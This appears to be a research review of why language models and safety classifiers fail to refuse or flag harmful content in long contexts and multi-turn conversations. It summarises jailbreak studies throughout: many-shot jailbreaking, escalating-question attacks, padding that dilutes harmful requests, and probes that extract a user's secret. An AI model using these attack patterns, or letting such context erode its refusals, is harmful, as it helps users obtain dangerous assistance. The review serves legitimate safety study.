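Three classifiers, including NemotronGuard V2, did slightly better at 32,000 words than at 16,000, so the decline is not as steady as Chen and colleagues describe. Almost 40% of WildGuard's outputs at the longest length were unreadable and counted as wrong, so its collapse is partly a failure to answer in the right format. At 16,000 words, one classifier still caught 79% of unsafe passages and another caught 2%, so how much length affects a model must depend heavily on its training and design.

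The team separated dilution from length by filling the same space with copies of the unsafe passage. Detection fell by about 18 points, from 85% to 67.5%, compared with 51 points for neutral filler. Most of the decline seems to come from the unsafe passage's shrinking share of the text. The comparison may slightly overstate the effect of dilution, because hundreds of copies also give a classifier hundreds of chances to detect the problem, which could hide some of the effect of length itself.

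The researchers then measured attention in six of the classifiers from the last token of the input, where the classifier produces its label. From the shortest texts to the longest, length grew by a factor of 128, but attention on the unsafe passage fell only by a factor of three to five, far less than if attention had been spread evenly over the text. When copies of the passage filled the text, attention to unsafe material rose slightly. The classifiers' scores for "unsafe" relative to "safe" fell along with attention, and the two remained correlated after the researchers adjusted for length.

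Two interventions suggest that this link is causal. In the first, the team hid everything except the unsafe passage, which raised detection in texts of 8,000 words or more from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they left the same amount of filler visible instead, it fell to 24.0%, so cutting the text down was not enough. (That last figure is odd, because the classifiers flagged almost a quarter of the texts with no unsafe passage in view. Some of their successes on long texts may be lucky false alarms.)

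In the second, the team picked the 5% of attention heads that most consistently favoured the unsafe passage over the filler. Multiplying these heads' attention to the passage by two, four and eight raised detection by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points, while the same change to randomly chosen heads lowered it very slightly. Attention to the passage evidently matters, but even the eightfold increase recovered less than a third of what hiding the filler did. The rest may depend on the other 95% of heads, or the filler may interfere in ways largely unrelated to how attention is divided.

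In 16,000-word texts standing in for a user's message, the classifiers also caught passages at the beginning or end about 31 points more often than passages further in. The amount of filler was the same in each case, so it can't explain the difference. Detection still fell with length when the team replaced Wikipedia with other material. It dropped by 33 points in Chinese text, 35 in computer code and 41 in real chat conversations, which are the kind of filler a long chat would contain.

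Chen and colleagues also tested two remedies that need no further training. One, chunking, splits the text into pieces, checks each separately, and flags the whole text if any piece looks unsafe. The other, sharpening, widens the gaps between attention scores in the selected heads, much as in the last column of the table of weights above. Across five sets of tests, chunking raised the average score by 22 points and sharpening raised it by 13. Most of these scores rose when unsafe text was caught and fell with false alarms. In the main test, chunking brought detection at 32,000 words nearly back to its level on short texts.

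In the main test, both remedies also raised false alarms, from 17% of safe texts to 29% with chunking and 22% with sharpening. In two other tests, on long model replies, sharpening lowered false alarms, while chunking raised them in one (from 26% to 32%) and lowered them slightly in the other. Chunking gives a classifier many chances to flag a safe text by mistake. When the team cut 32,000 words into 512 chunks, the classifiers flagged 75% of safe texts.

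*LongGuard* is strong evidence that dilution can hide harmful text from a model, but it is weaker evidence about refusal and doesn't show how often chat models comply because of dilution. A classifier only labels text, and its developers trained it mostly on short examples. A chat model has to find a request to answer it, so if it overlooked the harmful part, it would often fail to help with that part too. In an ordinary conversation, the newest request also comes at the end, right before the reply.

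### Chat models hold up better

The most direct test on chat models is a control condition in a study of something else. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) placed 100 plainly worded harmful requests in book text and gave them to 15 models. Without the book text, every model responded safely every time. On average, the models responded safely 96% of the time with 16,000 tokens of book text and 95% of the time with 64,000.

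Gemini 3 Flash fell much further than the average, from 100% to 72% and then 55%. The other 14 models averaged 97% at the longest length, with GPT-5.2 and both Claude models staying at 100%. Most of the small average loss had happened by 16,000 tokens, and four times as much text lowered the average by only about one more point.

The test was lenient, which makes this result less reassuring. Fu and colleagues counted a reply as unsafe only if it fully delivered what the request asked for, so partial answers counted as safe, as did replies from a model that never found the request. In a harmless version of the task, GPT-oss-20b succeeded only 75% of the time at 64,000 tokens, so some of its safe replies to harmful requests may have been failures to do the task rather than refusals. The harmful requests were also blunt ones from a well-known public collection, which models refuse easily. Length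 might weaken refusal more for borderline requests.

Older models did worse. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, asked three small general-purpose models to pick out harmful sentences from a list, and the models missed more as the list grew. In *LongSafety* (2025), safety declined steadily with length in Llama 3.1 models. GPT-4o's safety instead dropped sharply with the first 500 words of context and then hardly changed, which looks more like a response to having a document at all than like dilution. The shorter contexts in this test contained the paragraphs most relevant to the safety issue, so relevance changed along with length.

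*Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that long, harmless text on the same topic as the request raised the rate of harmful replies from Llama 3.1 8B from 23.7% to 58.8%, while unrelated text had much less effect. If only length mattered, both kinds of text should have had about the same effect.

*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) measured attention directly in the chat model Qwen3-14B. As the model wrote more harmless reasoning, its attention to the harmful part of the prompt fell relative to its attention to the harmless part. This means the attention scores themselves shifted in favour of the harmless part, because simple dilution would have reduced attention to both parts in the same proportion and left the ratio unchanged. The paper describes the result as dilution, but the shift is closer to reinterpretation than to running short of attention.

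### The case that length matters more than content

The strongest claim for length comes from Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*. They concluded that length is the main factor in the success of attacks that fill the context with many example exchanges before a harmful request. They tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 128,000 tokens, replacing the harmful examples with harmless ones, with a single exchange repeated many times, and with meaningless placeholder text. On the Llama models, the replacements often worked as well as the harmful examples, and sometimes better. Other researchers had assumed that these attacks work because the examples show an assistant giving harmful answers.

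Almost all of this happened when the prompt already contained a hostile instruction. When the instruction was harmless, the models mostly kept refusing, with exceptions mainly near the maximum length. Filler seems to have changed how well an existing attack worked, which is a much narrower finding than that filler weakens refusal by itself.

With a hostile instruction, the attacks did well at about 500 to 1,000 tokens, then became less successful as the context grew, and recovered only near the limit. This pattern doesn't look like steady wearing down either, since that would make attacks more successful as the context grew. Dilution might explain the dip, because the hostile instruction came first and the filler would have diluted it too, but it wouldn't explain the late recovery.

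Content mattered even here. When Kim and colleagues used continuous prose instead of question-and-answer pairs, the early weak point moved to between about 4,000 and 16,000 tokens. Harmless question-and-answer pairs also show an assistant complying repeatedly, so a tendency to stay consistent with that pattern could explain some of their effect, though it can't easily explain the effect of placeholder text. A version of Llama 3.1 8B with no post-training was vulnerable to the harmful examples and resisted the harmless ones. Post-training reversed this, so attention doesn't make the weakness to harmless filler inevitable. All these models date from 2024, and I would not assume that current ones share this weakness.

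### Agents can refuse more or less as text builds up

Agents read a lot of text unrelated to their instructions, so length should matter more for them than for chatbots. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) gave four agents harmful tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of padding. With random tokens as padding, GPT-4.1 nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to 10% according to the abstract, but only halved to 40% according to the results section. GPT-5's rate stayed high throughout. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate fell slightly at first, then rose as the padding approached its context limit.

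These results are hard to explain by exhaustion. In the simple rule h × R > θ, the stock R starts full, so a model should never refuse more than it did at the start, but GPT-4.1 nano refused about eight times as often. The padding also contained no refusals, so R should not have changed in any of the agents. An account that let Grok run out of the capacity to refuse and GPT-4.1 nano run out of the capacity to comply would fit any result.

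GPT-4.1 nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Grok's fell to zero. The agents were losing the ability to do the work at all, which helps to explain what went wrong. A confused model may refuse or botch the task, depending on how its developers trained it. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. Dilution can also increase or reduce refusals, because it weakens text that encourages the model to continue as well as instructions to stop.

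In more recent models, the effect is smaller but consistent in direction. Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, gave 11 models harmful requests with images, with and without tools for tasks such as zooming in and reading text. Tools raised the rate of failing to refuse in every model, by an average of 5.7 percentage points. The rate rose from 20.8% to 25.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4.

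One proposed explanation is that tool outputs bury the harmful request. Among requests that the same model had refused without tools, failures became more common with each extra tool call. But the models chose how many calls to make, and a model that is already going to help has more reason to keep using its tools. A better-controlled test replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original image, and the failure rate hardly changed (34.0% against 34.2%). The fake tool kept adding copies of the image to the context, which should have reduced failures if the models had been losing track of a harmful image. Repeating both the request and the image just before the final answer did reduce failures, by 7.6%, which is some evidence that the request gets buried.

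Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested the effects of turn count and token count separately in agents that had to follow formatting rules while investigating a software fault. Violations increased with the amount of text, but the number of turns made no detectable difference, as dilution predicts. But in the two models where Gamage compared different kinds of added text, the content of that text accounted for at least 62% of the effect.

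Gamage also found that rules against doing something weakened over the conversation, while rules requiring something did not. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, yet it always included a required reference number. Both rules came from the same document, so losing attention to that document should have weakened both. The difference probably arose because every earlier reply contained the reference number, giving the model examples to copy, while obeying a ban leaves nothing to copy. A refusal, unlike the absence of bullet points, does leave text that the model can copy.

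### What dilution shares with a limited resource

A long conversation can leave a language model with little attention for any particular sentence, and starting a new conversation restores it. If "wearing down" means only this, it can happen to a language model.

A language model computes a complete new set of attention weights for every token it writes, so concentrating on one passage now doesn't reduce the attention available for the next token. A refusal dilutes earlier text only by its length, and refusals tend to be short. If a refusal takes 40 tokens and a helpful answer takes 600, ten refusals add 400 tokens to the context and ten helpful answers add 6,000. On the dilution account, a model that has written ten long, helpful answers should therefore be more likely to stop refusing than one that has refused ten times.

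Leaving a chat overnight doesn't restore a model's tendency to refuse, because the context is the same in the morning. Harmless small talk only adds to the dilution.

Dilution also acts only on text, whereas a model's tendency to refuse comes largely from its weights. Filler can weaken a rule in the system prompt, so the model may still recognise the harm but have less reason to refuse. It can also draw attention away from the words that make a request harmful. The estimate h then falls, and the model complies because it reads the request as more innocent than it is. The shrinking preference for "unsafe" in *LongGuard* looks like this second kind of failure, which is closer to the reinterpretation account than to fatigue.

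## How a fixed policy can fail gradually

A model that applies the same rule throughout a conversation can still soften its refusals turn by turn until it complies, if each turn adds a little evidence about what kind of conversation it is in. A gradual decline therefore doesn't by itself show that the model's resistance has been worn down.

Jurors can change their minds in this way. As the defence calls its witnesses, a juror may go from near certainty of guilt to serious doubt, and at some point their verdict changes. The standard of proof has stayed the same, and the juror is still as able to convict as before.

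### Adding up the evidence

Bayes' rule states how an ideal reasoner revises a probability when new evidence arrives. Let H mean that a request is harmful, and let e be the content of the latest turn. Then

P(H | e) / P(not H | e) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(e | H) / P(e | not H)]

where the upright bar means "given". The first bracket holds the odds that the request was harmful before the turn. The second compares how likely the turn is if the request is harmful with how likely it is if the request is harmless. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so after n turns

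L_n = L_0 + w_1 + w_2 + … + w_n

L is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the request is harmful. Each w is the logarithm of the second bracket for one turn, given everything before it. A w is negative if the turn fits a harmless conversation better. The probability can be recovered from L as p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)), where e is now the number 2.718.

Suppose a model starts with log-odds of +4 that the conversation is harmful. The user then adds one detail per turn, each about 2.2 times as likely in a harmless conversation as in a harmful one. The natural logarithm of 2.2 is about 0.8, so each turn lowers the log-odds by about 0.8.

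| Turn | Log-odds | Probability of "harmful" (%) | Fall since the row above (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.0 | 98.2 | |
| 1 | 3.2 | 96.1 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 91.7 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 83.2 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 69.0 | 14.2 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 19.0 |

If the model refuses whenever the probability is above 50%, it refuses for four turns and complies on the fifth. Every turn contributed the same amount of evidence and the rule never changed, even though the probabilities fall slowly at first and then sharply. The stock model with invented numbers also stopped refusing after five refusals, so we can't tell from the shape of the decline which of the two mechanisms produced it.

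The two differ in what makes the model stop refusing. A single detail 55 times as likely in a harmless conversation as in a harmful one would lower the probability as much as all five turns did. Ten turns that carried no evidence would leave it at 98%. If the user revealed a bad motive after turn 5, worth +3, the probability would rise back to 95%.

A gradual decline in the average refusal rate may not describe any single conversation. If a hundred conversations each flip from firm refusal to full compliance in one step, ten of them at each turn, the average falls steadily from 100% to zero over ten turns.

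### Learning from many examples

The clearest early measurements come from Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), who tested models that are now long out of date. They filled the context with scripted exchanges in which an assistant complied with harmful requests, then added a new request. On Claude 2.0, five examples had no effect, while 256 worked consistently. Behind this apparent jump was a smooth curve:

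−ln P = C × n^(−α) + K

P is the probability of a harmful answer after n examples, and its logarithm is averaged over many requests. C sets the starting level, α sets how fast examples take effect, and K is a floor. With invented values of C = 10, α = 0.5 and K = 0, one example gives a probability of 0.005%, 16 give 8%, and 256 give 54%. Anyone who tested the model with only a handful of examples would think it was safe. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reports the same kind of curve for Llama 3.1 8B.

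Anil and colleagues found similar curves on ordinary tasks such as trivia and commonsense questions, where more examples made the correct answer more likely. The simplest explanation is that the model learns from context in the same way in both cases, since getting better at trivia doesn't use up its capacity to give wrong answers.

The kind of examples mattered as well as the number. When the final request involved deception, examples drawn only from discrimination failed, but examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception. This makes sense if the model infers from narrow examples that the assistant helps with one kind of harmful request, and from varied examples that it helps with anything.

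Ordinary safety training lowered the probability of a harmful answer when the prompt contained no examples, but it did not make that probability rise more slowly as examples were added. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, reached a similar conclusion by comparing versions of Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. In the worked example, this would mean training raises the starting point without changing the steps. Starting at +6 instead of +4 would delay compliance from the fifth turn to the eighth. I would not assume this still holds for current models, whose training is very different.

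These results support gradual failure under a fixed policy better than they support the reinterpretation account in particular, because the final request stays plainly harmful throughout. The examples probably change the model's expectation of how the assistant in the transcript behaves, which is close to what earlier sections called consistency. But Kim and colleagues found that harmless examples often worked just as well on Llama models. That finding doesn't fit this explanation well either, although it mostly held when the prompt already contained a hostile instruction.

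### Putting text and steering on one scale

If context works by adding evidence to a running total, other ways of moving that total should combine with it in a predictable way. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested this with activation steering, which means adding a direction to a model's hidden states while it runs. They gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 yes-or-no questions about whether it would say a given statement. The scripted answers fitted a persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. They then measured how likely the model was to give the persona's answer to a new question, and fitted

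log-odds of the persona = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

N is the number of examples and m is the strength of the steering. The other letters are fitted numbers: b is the starting log-odds, a is the effect of one unit of steering, and γ is the weight of the examples. The exponent makes later examples count less than earlier ones. These are the log-odds of the unwanted persona, so they start below zero and rise.

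Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the persona takes over:

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

With invented values of b = −4, γ = 0.5 and α = 0.5, the switch comes at 64 examples without steering. Steering by +1 moves it to 36 examples, and steering by −1 delays it to 100.

Across the five personas, the equation's predictions correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.98, and its predicted switching points with the real ones at 0.97. It did about as well on Llama 3.1 70B, which needed far fewer examples. Steering adds no text and involves no refusals, yet it can have the same effect as a specific number of examples. That is easier to explain if both change the same total than if the examples wear the model down.

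The equation has limits. Under very strong steering, the model's answers moved towards chance, and in one other model steering had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues also fitted it to average behaviour, so individual runs may be much less orderly. Agreeing with a nihilist's opinions is also quite different from helping with an attack.

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a direction in a model's hidden states that tracks whether the model represents its user as hostile or well-meaning. Position along this direction predicted how often the model refused. Shifting only this estimate towards "well-meaning" cut refusals of the same harmful requests from 98% to 62%, while shifting its estimates of unrelated user traits did not have this effect. A model's estimate of its user's intent therefore seems to partly determine whether it refuses. Other factors must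 matter too, because the refusal rate levelled off instead of falling to zero.

### How far a conversation can move a model's answers

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied more natural conversations. They asked each model a question, gave it something to do, and asked the question again. "Belief" here means only the answer a model gives.

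In two of the activities, another model argued with the tested model for up to ten rounds, either in an open debate or using an assigned persuasion technique. The questions were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety queries. In the other two, the tested model read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, or researched them itself, and answered 51 political survey questions. The table shows the percentage of stated answers that changed. The persuasion column covers arguments based on information.

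| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Grok 4 | | | 27.2 | 10.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | | | 13.0 | 9.5 |

The figures for debate and persuasion are probably high because Geng and colleagues picked safety queries that one model accepted and another refused. Answers to such borderline questions should be easy to change.

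The direction of the changes is more informative than their size. Claude often refused the safety queries, which made it more likely to persuade the other model that a query might be harmful. So a long argument can make a model more cautious, which a gradual loss of resistance can't explain. Reading also moved the models' stated views towards the politics of the text. If length alone were responsible, conservative and progressive texts should have moved those views in the same direction.

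In the persuasion test, models mostly changed their stated answers in the early rounds, while the actions they chose in related tasks kept changing as the conversation went on. We would expect answers to change early and then level off if later rounds mostly repeat the same arguments. Actions may have changed more slowly because models need more evidence to act on a view than to state it, but Geng and colleagues didn't test that.

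Geng and colleagues blanked out the sentences most relevant to each survey question, but the changes in the models' answers did not consistently shrink. In one set of tests with conservative texts, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers with the full text and 90% with the 200 most relevant sentences removed. They conclude that the overall framing mattered more than specific information. That fits a model that estimates what kind of text it is in, and doesn't fit one that learns facts and revises its opinions accordingly. However, their software chose sentences by similarity of meaning and may have missed some that were important to the argument.

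### Can the updating account fit any curve?

The reinterpretation account may explain too much. Given any sequence of probabilities, someone can call the change in log-odds at each turn "evidence", and the sum will match the data perfectly.

Good fits to smooth curves are therefore weak evidence. Arora and colleagues compared their Bayesian formula with three others on seven models. The typical error, as a share of the average value, was 0.163 for the Bayesian formula and between 0.160 and 0.168 for the others. They say this does not prove that language models are Bayesian. However, the Bayesian formula predicted better in small models trained on artificial data. When fitted to the first 5% of each curve, it had an error of 0.049 on the rest, compared with 0.062 for the next best formula.

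The correlation of 0.98 that Bigelow and colleagues found is also a little less impressive than it sounds. They tested the equation on steering strengths they had left out of the fit, but many of these lay between strengths they had included. A flexible smooth curve will usually predict values between the points it was fitted to.

The updating account is testable because it predicts what should and shouldn't move the estimate. Neutral text and exact repetition should barely move it, because they carry almost no evidence either way. Contrary evidence should move it back by an amount that matches the strength of that evidence.

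*Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) tests both neutral text and reversal, using factual questions instead of harmful requests. The user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer before a final instruction to answer factually. Across 14 combinations of model and test set, the measure of the pressure's remaining effect averaged 0.303, compared with −0.007 after a neutral history with the same number of turns. When the user had argued just as insistently for the correct answer, the model gave that answer a probability of 0.755 after the final instruction, so insistence alone did no harm.

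The updating account predicts the neutral result, although the neutral messages were reminders to be factual and may have helped the model a little. But some safety classifiers miss an unsafe passage when it is surrounded by filler, which contradicts the same prediction, so something besides evidence must matter in at least some systems.

The 0.303 is harder to interpret. Even if beliefs reverse cleanly, the reset might not remove the effect, because an instruction to answer factually doesn't contradict anything the user said earlier. If the pressure contributed −4 and the instruction only +1, most of the effect should remain. An explicit retraction by the user would be a fairer test. Lampinen and colleagues tried something similar by adding an exchange in which the model criticised its own claims to spiritual powers. The internal representation of truth moved only partly back towards normal.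 They prefer to describe such changes as the model playing a role, and a change of role needn't reverse as neatly as a change in a probability.

A stricter test would decide in advance how much each user message should count as evidence. Readers who had not seen the model's replies could estimate how much more likely each message is in a harmless conversation than in a harmful one. Their estimates would then predict the turn at which the model complies. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) already measures the other half of this comparison by adding up the changes in a model's log-odds after each new piece of evidence, which gives a total that doesn't depend on where the model started.

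### Models are poor Bayesian reasoners

An ideal Bayesian reasoner's predictions should not change, on average, because of data it generated itself. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, had models predict an item in a sequence either directly or after generating several earlier items themselves. In some settings, the predictions drifted when the sequences were long. The researchers concluded that learning from context is not Bayesian in the models they tested, which included Llama 2 and GPT-4.

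Newer findings are mostly similar. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that models without reasoning do not update their beliefs accurately. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger models came closer to following the theorem, but every model tested updated less than it should have. In the games studied in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), the updates became smaller and less accurate as the interaction went on.

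The argument about gradual failure still holds even if the model weighs the evidence incorrectly. If the model in the worked example counted only 60% of each turn's evidence, it would comply on the ninth turn instead of the fifth. If it counted 150%, it would comply on the fourth. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) argues more generally that a Bayesian model can be useful for a system that only roughly follows it, partly because the system's departures from the model are informative.

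*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tracked the estimates of seven models turn by turn. When the models watched a biased coin, their predictions usually moved in the right direction, but small models moved too little and large ones often moved too far. In another test, the models judged whether a Reddit poster was in the wrong as details of the dispute came out. Some conversations presented the details plainly, with neutral acknowledgements in between. In others, a simulated user told the story and the model replied as an adviser. The models were less likely to blame the user when they replied as advisers, although the underlying facts were the same.

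An ideal reasoner would reach the same verdict either way. One likely reason for the difference is that a model's sympathetic replies become part of its context, where they may count as evidence that the user deserves sympathy. A model's refusals could weaken in the same way, with each accommodating reply adding to the weight of the user's own messages. Refusal would then decline faster than the user's evidence justifies, even without a reserve of resistance to use up. In the larger models, the bias was strongest early on and shrank as more facts arrived, whereas a loss of resistance should have grown.

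### Sudden shifts

In the STAR conversations, most of the fall in the refusal projection came at the first turn. A running total can drop that fast if one message carries a lot of evidence, as STAR's opening message may have done. Behaviour can also flip after a small change if the total is already close to the threshold. In the equation Bigelow and colleagues fitted, a slight increase in steering or a few more examples has a large effect near the switching point but little effect far from it.

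If an account allows both slow and sudden failures, its proponents need to specify when a sudden one would count against it. Suppose the probability of "harmful" falls from 96% to 10% in a single turn. The log-odds must have dropped by about 5.4, so the message would have to be some 220 times as likely in a harmless conversation as in a harmful one. If readers find that the message was bland, the updating account is wrong about that conversation. If a small change in probability flips the model from refusing to complying, its probability of refusing should already have been close to 50% before the last message. Researchers can check this in any model whose token probabilities are available, but the replies alone would show only a refusal followed by compliance.

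## Does the content and order of a conversation matter more than its amount?

If a conversation overcomes refusal by giving the model evidence, ten turns with the right content should work far better than ten turns of anything else. If refusing wears a model down, or length dilutes its rules, the number of turns should matter a lot. In *SoK*, Li and colleagues tested this contrast by comparing an accumulation hypothesis (the volume of context matters) with an organisation hypothesis (the arrangement of harmful intent matters). Their main experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, so the success rates are out of date, but the differences between conditions are still informative.

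### Asking again compared with escalating

The first experiment used 100 harmful requests and allowed up to ten turns for each. In the first condition, the attacker simply asked. In the second, called persistence, the attacker repeated the refused request up to ten times with minor rewording and no new context. In the third, the attacker escalated from harmless related questions towards the harmful request. GPT-4o judged the replies, and a request counted as a success if any reply within the ten turns was harmful enough. The table shows the percentage of requests that succeeded.

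| Model | Asked once | Persistence | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34 | 37 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43 | 45 | 82 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 18 | 71 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 5 | 9 | 44 |

Nine extra tries added only two to six successes per 100 requests, which could be chance. Among the 88 requests that had failed the first time, repetition added about six successes, or less than 1% per extra try. If GPT-4o had instead had an independent 12% chance of complying with every request on every try, about 72% of the requests would have succeeded within ten tries, as many as with escalation.

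The figure could be this low because some requests are easy and the rest nearly impossible, or because each refusal makes the next more likely. Neither explanation involves wearing the model down. In the stock model with invented numbers, a request with an estimated harm of 0.9 succeeded on the sixth try. If the stock drained anywhere near that fast, it would be obvious here.

*Benchmarking Factual Robustness of LLMs via Multi-conversation Persuasion* (2026) uses the term "refusal inertia" for the second possibility, in which earlier refusals help a model to stay consistent. When each attempt began a new conversation, with no earlier refusals to rely on, the attacker succeeded within eight attempts in 96% of 50 cases. The researchers take this as support for refusal inertia. However, if each attempt independently had a 33% chance of success, at least one of eight would also succeed 96% of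 the time, so we can't infer much about inertia without a matching series of attempts within one conversation.

Persistence tests the resource account well but controls poorly for length. Li and colleagues describe the persistence and escalation conversations as comparable in length, and both had the same limit on turns. But refusals tend to be much shorter than helpful answers, so escalation probably put much more text into the context. Persistence also filled the history with refusals, which may have offset a real effect of length.

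A better control would put harmless, unrelated chat of equal length before the same request. The book-text experiment by Fu's team comes close, and most of its chat models kept refusing plainly worded requests after 64,000 tokens. Length is therefore unlikely to explain a jump from 12% to 71% within ten turns, though that jump involved different models and requests.

### The second experiment is less clear

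Li and colleagues also tested order directly. They asked a series of questions already labeled by how malicious they were, then made one of 50 harmful requests. In the first schedule, the questions became steadily more malicious. In the second, the attacker kept reusing mild questions, and in the third, the questions covered the available levels in random order. All three schedules had the same number of turns. The table shows the percentage of requests that succeeded.

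| Model | Rising | Mild repeated | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 96 | 96 | 24 |
| Vicuna-13B | 100 | 100 | 28 |
| Mistral | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Qwen2 | 100 | 96 | 94 |
| ChatGLM | 74 | 66 | 60 |
| Llama-3 | 82 | 46 | 48 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72 | 48 | 66 |

They write that the rising schedule was the strongest on all the models. No alternative beat it, but it tied with mild repetition on both Vicuna models and with random order on Mistral. They also describe its advantage on ChatGLM as especially large, though its lead over mild repetition there was eight points, or four requests out of 50. The rising schedule had a clear advantage over mild repetition only on Llama-3 and Gemma.

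The tie on Vicuna-7B is more likely a ceiling effect than a sign that escalation makes no difference to that model. The reported gains imply that the model started at about 6%. In a related experiment on the pace of escalation, it reached 98% or more after the first step, whatever pace followed. The evenly paced version needed 57 exchanges on Vicuna-7B, barely more than one per request, compared with 262 on Llama-3. The rising and mild schedules both open with mild questions, so if a model complies almost immediately, the two conditions are practically the same conversation. That would also explain why the average harmfulness scores were identical, at 4.84 out of 5.

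The tie doesn't support accumulation either, because random order had the same number of turns and succeeded only 24% of the time on Vicuna-7B. One plausible reason is that a random order often puts a blatant question early, the model refuses it, and the refusal affects the rest of the conversation. Li and colleagues didn't check this, but they could by counting the refusals in each schedule.

On Llama-3, order seems to matter a lot. Asking the questions in rising order of maliciousness raised success from 48% to 82%, while random order did no better than repeating mild questions. On Gemma, random order came within three requests of rising order and beat mild repetition by 18 points, so including the more malicious questions seems to have mattered more than arranging them. The experiment shows that conversations with the same number of turns can have very different results, but not that steady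 escalation is always the reason.

Mild repetition still raised Llama-3 from roughly zero to 46%, which is the best evidence for accumulation in either experiment. But the repeated questions were not filler. They were still somewhat malicious, and if the model answered them, its own answers gave it a pattern to continue. Unrelated questions would have shown how much of the 46 points came from having a longer conversation. (Llama-3 had complied with 34% of direct requests in the first experiment, so the two sets of requests evidently differ in difficulty, and we shouldn't compare percentages between the experiments.)

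More turns sometimes reduced the attack's success. On Qwen2, one version of the escalation succeeded 36% of the time after the first step and 90% after the second, but then its success rate fell to 18% and 10%. If the model started with a full capacity to refuse and the conversation wore it down, it is hard to explain why the model resisted more at the end than at the beginning. A change in how the model interpreted the conversation could explain this, because the later questions were more openly malicious. In the separate STAR study, Li and colleagues had also found that shuffling the conversation history reduced compliance, although the content stayed the same.

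*SoK* reports another comparison with a fixed amount of conversation, this time seven turns and the same number of retries. Success rose on all four models as the attacker became better at choosing what to send. On GPT-4o, it rose from 54% with a plan fixed in advance to 82% with an attacker that reasoned about the conversation so far. On Gemini 3.1 Flash, the newest model in the test, it rose from 27% to 47%. Extra turns can't explain these increases, but adaptation may not fully explain them either, because the better attacker also had more plans to choose from.

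*MT-JailBench* reports that measured success rates like these change substantially with the judge, because judges disagree about when partial progress counts as success. This is a bigger problem when comparing different studies than within these experiments, where the same model judged every condition.

### Turns that add no pressure

*MultiBreak* (2026) reports that attacks succeed more often as the number of turns increases, and that multi-turn attacks beat single-turn ones written for the same harmful aims. This seems to support accumulation, but the researchers grouped the attacks by how many turns a successful jailbreak had needed. A six-turn attack is one that somebody had already found to work with six turns, each containing something the attacker chose. The trend shows that longer attacks can be stronger, but it doesn't show whether the extra turns or the extra content made them so.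 The longer attacks may also have had different aims.

To separate the effects of content and order from the effect of amount, researchers need turns that don't push the model towards anything. *PrivDrift* (2026) comes close, although it tests keeping secrets rather than refusing harmful requests. A user's secret appears early in the conversation, several unrelated topics follow, and then standard probes are used to try to extract the secret. Depending on the model, it leaked to at least one probe in between 38.7% and 54.6% of the conversations.

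The number of unrelated topic shifts made little difference. Its association with leakage, measured by Cramér's V (0 means none, 1 means perfect), was between 0.07 and 0.11 for the three models. The strength of the persuasion had a significant effect on all three, but the direction varied. GPT-OSS-120B leaked less under hard pressure than under milder pressure, perhaps because pressure made the probe look suspicious. Qwen3-VL-235B leaked most under hard pressure, and DeepSeek-R1 leaked least under medium pressure. If pressure simply wore down resistance, GPT-OSS should have leaked more under the hardest pressure.

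The absence of a length effect is weaker evidence than it looks. Extra text could reduce leaks by diluting the secret and increase them by diluting whatever makes the model protect it, so the two effects could cancel out. The conversations were also fairly short compared with the models' context limits.

Neutral text can change a model's behaviour too. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) examined whether persuading an AI agent about one thing affects how it later carries out an unrelated task. As a control, the researchers gave agents a neutral passage of the same length as the persuasive one. The agents behaved substantially differently after the neutral passage than after no passage. If the researchers had compared persuasion only with an empty context, they would have attributed this difference to persuasion.

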